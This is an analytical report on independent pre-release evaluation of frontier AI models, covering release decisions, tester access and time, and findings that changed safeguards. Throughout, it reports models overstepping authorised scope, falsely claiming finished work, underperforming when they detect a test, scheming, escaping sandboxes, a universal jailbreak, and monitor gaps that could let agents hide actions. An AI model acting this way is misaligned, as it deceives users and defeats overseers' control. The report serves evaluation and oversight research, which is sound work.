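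According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which Jain did not name. OpenAI had advertised GPT-6 Astra as better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, so releasing GPT-6.1 would have been a public step backwards.

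Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and the risk that a model will carry on without permission. The long-running model had shown the same combination of strengths and faults. Customers who want an agent to finish a job would probably have welcomed the persistence, much as they had liked HH's flattery, so OpenAI gave up something that could have helped sales.

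According to the reports, OpenAI's internal tests led it to cancel the launch, so a developer can stop a release without an outside evaluator finding the problem. Outside pressure may still have mattered, since OpenAI cancelled the launch only days after it had suspended training of its most capable models on tasks involving external tools. It suspended that training because a different model had reached a public chatbot on 20 September during training that should have been offline. Mint reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes but that OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run.

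On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had used the time to set up stronger safeguards and had recently resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their internet access.

The new model still had some of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by Mowshowitz (blogging as thezvi) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. This resembles Jain's complaint about how GPT-6.1 reported to users. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, repeats a headline that the model is twice as likely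 to hide coding failures but doesn't establish what it is being compared with, so the figure is of little use.

OpenAI may have fixed the more dangerous fault, in which the model worked beyond its authorised scope, and decided to accept incomplete reports. Or it may have applied a lower standard the second time. GPT-6.1's scores on the two unnamed evaluations would help decide between these explanations. Bloomberg notes that the launch came days before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. A rival might want a new model on the market at such a moment, but the timing proves nothing about OpenAI's motives. On the reporting fault, at least, OpenAI found that the model had got worse and released it anyway. It also published the finding, which gives customers a reason to check the model's work.

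OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 could tell when it was being tested than it had found in GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, its scores will understate how badly it behaves with customers. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 sensed it was being tested and, deliberately or not, did worse on some biological tests as a result, which would make it look less dangerous than it is. He infers this from conflicting results, and two sets of testers might get different scores for more ordinary reasons. But if he is right, a developer could run every test it had planned and still not know how its model behaves.

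### Warnings that leave no record

Three cases from one company are too few to show whether OpenAI learned from GPT-4o and now listens to its testers. The sequence is consistent with that explanation, but other differences between the cases could explain the outcomes just as well. HH had good scores and only people's impressions counted against a launch, whereas GPT-6.1 had bad scores. OpenAI also had far more to fear from another incident by September 2026 than it did in April 2025.

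The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only failures that people noticed. HH's flattery was so crude that users mocked it within hours, and OpenAI withdrew HH within days. These users had no special access or formal role in the release, but their complaints led to the withdrawal after the company's own testers had failed to stop the release. GG had a milder form of the same fault, drew no comparable backlash, and went back into service. A fault that is too subtle for users to notice, or that harms only people other than the user, might never produce a case report.

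Successful warnings are also easy to miss, because when a tester finds a fault early and an engineer fixes it the same week, there is no cancelled launch to report. GPT-6.1 Astra made the news because OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for the following month and told a newspaper why. Before HH reached any users, OpenAI had discarded most of the other candidates for the April update, partly because of their safety scores. Some of those candidates, which the public has never heard of, may have been worse than HH.

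## How an outside finding could change a release decision

OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests and withdrew HH because of a wave of user complaints. An outside evaluator lacks both the authority to cancel a launch and the influence of millions of users. It can test a model and report its findings, but someone else has to act on them. Those findings could change a release decision in at least six ways, each of which works only under certain conditions.

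### Six routes of influence

Most obviously, an outside evaluator could change a release decision by finding a flaw that the company missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that outsiders can see more because they are less prone to groupthink, in which members of a close-knit team keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. An evaluator that works with several developers can also check one company's model for flaws it found in another's.

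Whether outside evaluators find anything new depends on which version of the model they can test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, asked four models questions about dangerous chemistry, worded mildly enough not to trigger a refusal. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to make a weapon. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the mild questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. The mild questions alone would have made these two models look equally risky, while the dangerous requests alone would have made o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored far lower on the mild questions. Bowen and colleagues relied on the mild questions because they could not get versions of the models without safeguards. They argue that government institutes should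 have such versions, which show what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed.

An outside test can also prevent a company from choosing not to know about a defect. In the earlier invented example, a company that bore 10 percent of the harm and had to announce any defect would have refused even a free test, because an unknown defect cost it 10 and a known one cost it 13 (8 for the repair and 5 in lost sales). If an outsider runs the test and publishes the result, the company loses the 5 in sales whatever it does next. It then repairs the defect, because the repair costs 8 and releasing the model as it is would cost it 10 in harm.

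An outside finding can change a release decision only if the company cannot turn the evaluator away or steer it towards harmless questions, and at present companies usually can. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that developers still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they tell the public.

Sometimes a company's staff already suspect a flaw, and an outside evaluator can support them. Before HH's launch, OpenAI's Model Behavior team suspected that something was off but had no finished test to back this up. An outsider with a sycophancy test could have given the team a number to show its managers. Managers may also find an outside report harder to dismiss than a colleague's doubts, particularly if the board will read the report too.

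An outside finding can change a release decision only if staff can speak to evaluators without risking their jobs. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who believe Balesni and Korbak have a reason to keep their doubts from evaluators.

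A company can lose sales or trust when a finding is published. Brundage and colleagues expect governments and regulated industries to prefer suppliers that pass a rigorous audit, and insurers to use audit results when they set prices. Job candidates can also apply pressure. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. He gives no figures, and Anthropic benefits from its reputation for safety, so this is weak evidence.

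Publicity can change a release decision only if the evaluator is free to publish and the audience cares about the flaw. Customers who like a model's flattery may not leave because of a report about it, and a business customer may not mind that a model could help someone attack a stranger. Publicity will therefore probably threaten sales least when it concerns the flaws that companies already have the least reason to look for. Journalists, voters and potential employees may still care about harm that customers ignore.

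A law or contract can make a release depend on the result of an outside evaluation, so the evaluator doesn't need to persuade the company. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test frontier models, and under his proposal a regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. A large customer or an insurer could write a similar condition into a contract.

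Such a condition needs a threshold that both sides can apply, which is hard to write. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht describes a "rabbit-duck problem", named after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. Many evaluations find that a model does something dangerous under particular conditions. People who were already worried take this as confirmation, while sceptics answer that the testers set up the conditions to produce the behaviour. If a law banned the release of models that scheme (secretly work against their developers), worried people and sceptics could have the same argument at every launch.

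Finally, a common standard can reduce the competitive disadvantage of acting on a finding. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called this a very substantial delay because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stops to fix a flaw would still lose time under a common standard, but its rivals could not get further ahead by skipping the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the burden and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

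The standard would therefore have to cover every serious competitor, including those abroad. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A delay may cost companies less than they fear, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced it. But this is one day's trading in a volatile stock. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day on the market, less than two weeks earlier, and had since settled at around $1.3 trillion.

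Evaluators have begun to adopt a common standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for their work. It could stop a developer from seeking out an evaluator that accepts worse terms. But it doesn't set a threshold that a model must meet before release, so it doesn't protect a careful company from a rival that ignores its own bad results.

### From finding to decision

For new information to change a release, the evaluator has to find the flaw, report it in time, and persuade the company to act. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that the company has missed and would not find by itself before release. In this invented example, the evaluator has a 0.6 chance of finding the flaw. If it does, there is a 0.5 chance that it reports the flaw before the decision, and if the report comes in time, there is a 0.5 chance that the company heeds it. The chance that the evaluator changes the release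 is then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Out of 100 such flaws, the evaluator would find 60, report 30 in time and change the release in 15 cases. If the evaluator reported every finding in time, the number of changed releases would double to 30.

With these numbers, testing better would help less than testing earlier. An evaluator that found every flaw, but reported only half of them in time, would raise the result from 0.15 to 0.25. A second evaluator, equally good and entirely independent, would raise the chance that at least one finds the flaw from 0.6 to 0.84, which would raise the result from 0.15 to 0.21. In practice the gain would be smaller, because evaluators who use similar methods tend to miss the same flaws.

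A change in one of these chances can affect the others. If an evaluator starts earlier, it may have to test an unfinished model, which could lower its chance of finding the flaw to, for example, 0.5. If every report arrived in time, the overall chance would then be 0.25 instead of 0.30. Giving the evaluator more time with the model would improve both its chance of finding the flaw and its chance of reporting it in time. A late report can still lead the company to add safeguards after release or change its next model, but it can't change the original decision.

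Even a useful evaluator might rarely change a release by this route. If one model in ten had a serious flaw that the company had missed, the evaluator in the example would change 1.5 percent of releases. Over 40 launches, it would more likely than not change none. A short record with no changed releases is therefore weak evidence that outside evaluators are useless. The calculation also leaves out cases in which the company already knew about the flaw and the outside report helped worried staff win the argument.

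Whether companies heed evaluators is the hardest part to observe. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators working inside a company may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on its decisions. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme, is one of these evaluators.

Leicht thinks companies and governments may take findings less seriously over time, as they get used to launches going ahead despite alarming results. He imagines a sceptic arguing that evaluators had worried about o1 too, and that nothing terrible happened when OpenAI released it. To prevent this, he wants evaluations to end in a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Evaluators, or a neutral body that combines their results, would also state whether their concern was about the current model or about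 where the technology was heading. Such recommendations would make evaluators' influence easier to measure, because anyone could compare the advice with what the company did.

A few weeks before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, METR had reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This estimate may have contributed to the decision. But Amodei said Anthropic was holding itself to a higher standard of safety, and he had already called for a slower pace in September, so an outsider cannot tell whether the estimate made any difference.

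### Objections to testing itself

Some objections would apply even if evaluators had unlimited access and complete independence. One is that tests predict real use poorly. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to know whether results mean much outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says results become less reliable as systems become more complex, because more things can vary. Another objection is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written of models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe no one is watching.

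Mallen nevertheless thinks tests can be very informative. He says they have provided strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not doing so to pursue a long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

A bad result is also usually more informative than a good one. A model that escapes from a well-built sandbox during a test has shown that it can, but one that stays inside may be unable to escape or may only have lacked the right prompt or enough time. The tests' poor ability to predict real-world behavior is therefore a stronger reason to doubt an evaluator's approval than its warnings. It is no reason to rely on the company's own tests instead, since they have the same weakness.

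Approval can do harm if people read too much into it. Suppose again that one model in ten has a serious flaw that the company missed, and that the evaluator finds 60 percent of such flaws. If the evaluator raises no false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance that the model has a serious flaw from 10 percent to about 4 percent. This is useful, but a hospital that took the report as proof of safety and stopped checking the model's answers could end up worse off than with no report. A developer makes this mistake more likely if it advertises the evaluator's name without stating the limits of the evaluator's work.

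Evaluators can reduce this danger by stating exactly what they checked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor verified itself and how much it took on trust. They also want conclusions to lapse when the model changes or an assumption behind them stops being true. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. These practices don't make a test more complete, but they give readers less excuse for treating it as complete.

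Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, argue that outside testing puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. An evaluator that looks for evidence of danger accepts that the company may go ahead if none turns up, but the campaigners think the company should have to prove that its work is safe. They also think that testing has little effect unless the law requires companies to act on the results, and that it takes money and talented people away from the campaign for such a law.

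Defenders of outside testing answer that a law requiring tests needs people who know how to do them, and that legislators find it easier to mandate an existing practice than to invent one. California gives this reply some support. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's governor signed laws setting standards for independent verification organisations and creating a registry of evaluators. But the laws followed a summer of serious incidents, which may have persuaded legislators more than the existence of evaluators did. The burden of proof is also a separate question from who does the testing, because even if the law required developers to prove that their models were safe, someone would still have to check the proof.

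### Objections to the present terms

The most serious objection to the terms on which evaluators now work is that an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may soften its findings. A developer can decline to invite a critical evaluator back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that tests are rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR has disclosed that it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. It otherwise takes no payment from AI companies and controls its own research methods.

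Personal ties could have the same effect. Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small field, and people who expect to work together again may be reluctant to embarrass one another. But many people who know enough to test a frontier model have worked at a company that builds one, so barring former employees would remove much of the expertise.

Evaluators that depend on a developer can still criticise it publicly, as METR did when it concluded that an Anthropic risk report did not support its own conclusion. Outsiders can't tell from this example how often evaluators tone down other findings, because a softened report looks the same to them as one from an evaluator that found little to criticise.

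More than 100 researchers and practitioners have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that proposes ways to make evaluators less dependent on developers. Under its conditions, no payment would depend on the findings, evaluators would have no other significant business with the developer, and their funding would be secure even if they published unflattering results. They could speak directly to the developer's board. The developer could remove sensitive details before publication, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy.

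Accenture, the consulting firm that became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, appears to fall short of these conditions. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. Accenture therefore has more to lose from a dispute with Anthropic than a nonprofit with its own funding would, though this doesn't show that it will hide anything.

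Companies might also cut their own testing once outsiders are doing some of it. Suppose a company catches 80 of 100 serious flaws, and the evaluator has the 0.15 chance from the earlier example of stopping each of the other 20 from reaching the public. On average, the evaluator stops 3 and 17 get through. If the company then tests less and catches only 76, the evaluator stops an average of 3.6 of the remaining 24, and 20.4 get through. The public would be slightly worse off than with no evaluator and the original testing, when 20 flaws would get through.

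Brundage and colleagues say that audits should complement a company's own safety work, not replace it, but they don't measure how companies respond. They also expect companies that anticipate outside review to build stronger safeguards earlier. Whether outside review increases or reduces a company's own safety work probably depends on what the evaluator examines. If the evaluator only repeats the company's tests, the company can save money by dropping them, but any cuts would show up in the report if the evaluator also checks how thoroughly the company tests its own models.

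Alarming results may also work as advertising. Evidence that a model can hack into networks suggests that it is good at programming, and Leicht argues that even findings about scheming helped OpenAI's claim to be on course for human-level AI. Developers can encourage this through the access they give evaluators and the results they feature in system cards. The press adds to the problem, because a model that schemes in 1 percent of trials makes almost as good a headline as one that schemes in 50 percent.

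Leicht wants evaluators to focus more on how likely a model is to misbehave in ordinary conditions, and on how much harm it would add to what a criminal could already do. A developer would find it harder to advertise that its model lies to one customer in a hundred than that the model is clever enough to lie. The results most useful for advertising may still be worth knowing, since a model that is good at hacking is dangerous whether or not its developer advertises that skill.

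### Testing before and during internal use

All six routes assume that a company can still prevent harm when it decides whether to release a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* challenges this assumption. Testing just before release makes sense for cars and toys, because the danger begins when customers get them, but a powerful AI model can cause harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended while helping with research.

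A company can withdraw a model from the public or stop its staff from using it, but as long as it keeps the model, someone could steal it. METR therefore recommends that developers forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and avoid building one that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. METR still considers testing before release necessary, though not sufficient.

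The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made this argument much less hypothetical. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Apollo adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. An outsider cannot find a gap in the monitoring by testing the model alone. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain from a wider role, but the timing of the attack supports its point.

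Evaluators who start earlier could influence more decisions. They might persuade a company to postpone training, keep an agent off the internet or limit which employees can use a model. The same three steps apply to each decision, but a report that arrives in time for the release may be months too late to affect the company's internal use of the model.

Some developers have begun to open these earlier stages to outsiders. In Apollo's pilot, six of its staff are to spend four months at OpenAI examining whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, and whether it occurs in internal use. They will also study whether a model's written reasoning would reveal this behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access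 Altman had promised.

Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make future models more capable. This gives evaluators some time to report before that research begins, but a fixed wait changes little unless a bad result would extend it. Amodei wants the law to go further and require companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use.

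Earlier testing also carries risks. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three in which models had reached real computer systems from test environments that another company had supplied. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In a similar OpenAI test, the environment was supposed to be isolated but had internet access. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. Irregular, the company that supplied the test, said that its customers' incidents all came from the same problem in one scenario.

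These accidents strengthen the case for secure test environments, and for records that let an evaluator work out later which runs a fault affected. They also show that an outside evaluator can create risks, especially when it handles a model that has no safeguards yet. A model tested early would still need testing again before release, because further training can introduce new flaws.

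## Outside tests of AI models: access, time and results

### How long testers get

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results about three weeks later, on 1 August. OpenAI then had six days to act on the results before it released the model on 7 August. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing times that developers and testers have disclosed, and GPT-5's is apparently the longest among recent models. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to research the list and checked only some of the entries, but other sources confirm several of them.

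Outside testing before release was rare until recently. METR tested two models, Claude 2 and GPT-4, between January and June 2023. By spring 2024, no developer had apparently given it early access to a newer one. In September 2024, it tested OpenAI's o1 models before launch.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
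| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or 3 weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
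| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (2 to 9 April) |

SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The dates given for SecureBio come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. According to the card, SecureBio tested versions that differed slightly from the one OpenAI released. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released model.

Many outside tests don't appear in the table because nobody disclosed how long they took, so the eight that do may not be typical. The Future of Life Institute collected some longer times in 2025. Google DeepMind told it that an outside evaluator of Gemini 2.5 Pro had three to five weeks, and xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4. Neither company named its testers, so the figures are hard to check. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

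UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) gives the time needed for different kinds of tests. Automated tests took a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. Tests in which people also searched for hidden abilities and new methods of attack took one to two weeks, and the most thorough kind took several weeks. UK AISI has probably become faster since then, but three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 can't have left time for much beyond automated tests.

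Apollo received two early versions of an Anthropic model on 24 and 26 January 2026, less than two weeks before its release. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic released the model on schedule without Apollo's opinion.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found no company that appeared to have offered more than 20, although xAI's figure, if true, would be higher. METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks, or exactly 20 business days, before its release, and may not have had the model for that whole time.

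A longer test isn't always better, because a tester who starts a month early may study a version quite unlike the final one. The developer must also assign staff to support the tester, and may have to postpone the launch. But Charnock and colleagues point out that with only one to three weeks, testers usually can't design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. They have to rely on tests they already have, which are likely to find the kinds of fault someone has thought of before.

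Testing times may be getting shorter. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. The table doesn't show whether times are shrinking, because it mixes different testers and companies.

A tester can also lose access altogether. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, although similar American organisations had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the White House then asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The report relies on unnamed sources quoted by Politico, and neither company had confirmed the request. If the report is right, national policy can now exclude an experienced evaluator even when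 the developer is willing to work with it.

### What testers can see and do

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, AL1, AL2 and AL3. At the lowest level, a tester has *black-box* access and can send the model prompts and read its answers, but can't look inside it. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's workings, and *white-box* access gives a full view. Each level also covers what the developer tells the tester and how much time the tester gets.

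| Level | What testers can do | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Question several versions, including one without training to refuse; read the model's written reasoning; switch filters on and off | The model's standing instructions, sensitive topics in its training data, its safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Also retrain the model on their own data and see how likely it is to choose each next word | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
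| AL3 (white-box) | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings, and study its filters separately | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Testers learn more from grey-box than black-box access partly because they can see the probabilities behind a language model's answers. The model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability and then picks one. A black-box tester sees only the choice, so has to repeat a prompt many times to learn how often the model would give a dangerous answer. A grey-box tester can look up the probability of a particular answer directly, even if the model would give it only once in a thousand attempts.

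A tester's chance of seeing a rare behaviour depends on the number of attempts. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 2 percent of attempts at a task. A tester who can run the task 150 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once (1 − 0.98^150). For a tester who can run it only 30 times, the chance is 45 percent.

Axios reports that researchers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap, with other testers. They soon reach the cap and can't finish large evaluations before the launch. More time doesn't help much if the cap stays the same.

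UK AISI's results for GPT-5.5 show how uncertain a result based on few attempts can be. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the best result for any model was three in ten. That difference could be due to chance, because a model with a 30 percent success rate would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15 percent of the time. UK AISI also found that GPT-5.5 kept improving as it received more computing power, up to the limit of the test, so the results may understate what a patient attacker could do with it.

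Cost also limits outside testing. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on serious software flaws that nobody had made public. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. An AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would have meant testing it on other people's computers.

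Developers give outside testers fairly generous black-box access. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI and UK AISI a version close to the final one and another that refused less often, and SecureBio tested with the biological filters off. OpenAI and Anthropic have also shared details of their safeguards with the two government institutes, including known weaknesses. But no evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model by January 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues. This may soon change. Mowshowitz reports that Goodfire, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will study the inside of OpenAI's models.

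Few of the tests in the first table clearly meet even the lowest level for time. Shortages of time and access make each other worse, because a tester with only a week can't read hundreds of pages of internal results or learn to use deeper access. But better access can make up for some of the lost time, since a tester who can read probabilities directly needs fewer attempts.

Companies have reasons to be careful about access. A tester who can see a model's probabilities might work out its size and design, and one who works for several developers could unintentionally pass secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, supervised visits and accounts that expire. They consider AL2 clearly within reach, but they base this on published information and practice elsewhere, not on a trial with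 a frontier developer.

Outside tests can also endanger other people. From 25 to 28 July 2026, UK AISI ran two cybersecurity challenges in which models had access to the open internet and some of their filters were off. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it uses such conditions to find out what a criminal could do with a model. Agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to a passage from the technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to tamper with a piece of software, and as part of this it created a GitHub account and contacted a volunteer who maintained the software. The attempts failed, and UK AISI knows of no harm. It has since tightened its security, but before handing over a version of a model without safeguards, a developer could reasonably ask how an evaluator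 will contain it.

### Findings that led to changes

UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking is the best-documented case of an outside finding that changed a model's safeguards before release. In six hours, UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a range of forbidden requests. It worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including those in long tasks the model carried out by itself. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI sent it to check had a configuration fault.

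OpenAI released the model anyway. Separate groups of outside experts had also attacked the safeguards, and the final version blocked every serious attack from those campaigns that OpenAI had verified. This is some evidence that the safeguards work against the attacks those groups found, but it doesn't show how well they would have withstood a second attempt by UK AISI. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledges that the new safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI can also detect and ban people who misuse the model.

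The case supports the claim that outsiders can strengthen safeguards, since OpenAI made the updates after UK AISI's finding, according to its system card. OpenAI might have made similar changes because of the other campaigns, but it doesn't say that anyone else had found the same technique. The case also suggests a limit to UK AISI's influence, because OpenAI didn't wait for a retest before launching. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described evaluation to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides on release. The original attack took only six hours to develop, so a second check would probably have delayed the launch by days rather than months.

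Government testers had also found flaws in ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. CAISI found two in the released system that an attacker could have combined to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed both within one business day, according to its account of its work with the two institutes. In the same account, OpenAI credits UK AISI with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. Some of these reports led OpenAI to retrain its filters or change how it enforced its policies.

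OpenAI had missed the two flaws CAISI found before launch, so it probably wouldn't have repaired them as soon without CAISI. The decision was also easy, because the flaws put paying customers at risk, the repair took a day, and the product stayed on the market throughout. In economic theory, a company has a strong incentive to act on a finding like that.

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They could read internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. Another could have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security restrictions and act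 with all of their user's permissions.

OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since repaired every flaw affecting the safeguards it uses, but they hadn't verified this when they published a summary in October. The monitors also covered more of OpenAI's systems by the end of the visit, because the company was already expanding them, so some of the gaps might have closed anyway. But the researchers could find these flaws only because OpenAI let them examine its systems, under close supervision and on devices that never left the building.

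Apollo made the strongest recommendation in any of these cases after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card of May 2025, the model schemed and deceived so often in the tests that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version the same month.

Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to a fault in the early version, which was far too willing to obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. Apollo often instructed the model to pursue a goal by any means, which would have brought out this fault. Anthropic said it applied its usual remedies after Apollo's tests and before release. If so, the version that worried Apollo was never a candidate for launch, and further training would have changed it whatever Apollo advised. The advice may still have made that work more urgent, but the system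 card gives no earlier launch plan, so readers cannot tell whether the advice changed it.

### Findings with no visible effect

Apollo also tested GPT-5.5 before its release, on an impossible programming task. The model falsely claimed to have finished it in 29 percent of attempts, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI published the result and reported no change to the release. Apollo hadn't asked for one, and found no evidence that the model posed a substantially greater risk of catastrophe through scheming than earlier models. Customers who relied on the model's reports might have disagreed about how much the fault mattered. Seven months later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar weakness, so the earlier finding doesn't seem to have led to a lasting fix.

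Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so criminals could retrain them to remove the safeguards, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw the models once people had copies. OpenAI therefore retrained them itself to see how dangerous they could become, and asked outside experts to review the experiment over several weeks. It changed the experiment on their advice, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it rejected the others. This is an unusually clear record of outside influence, but nothing indicates that OpenAI released different models as a result.

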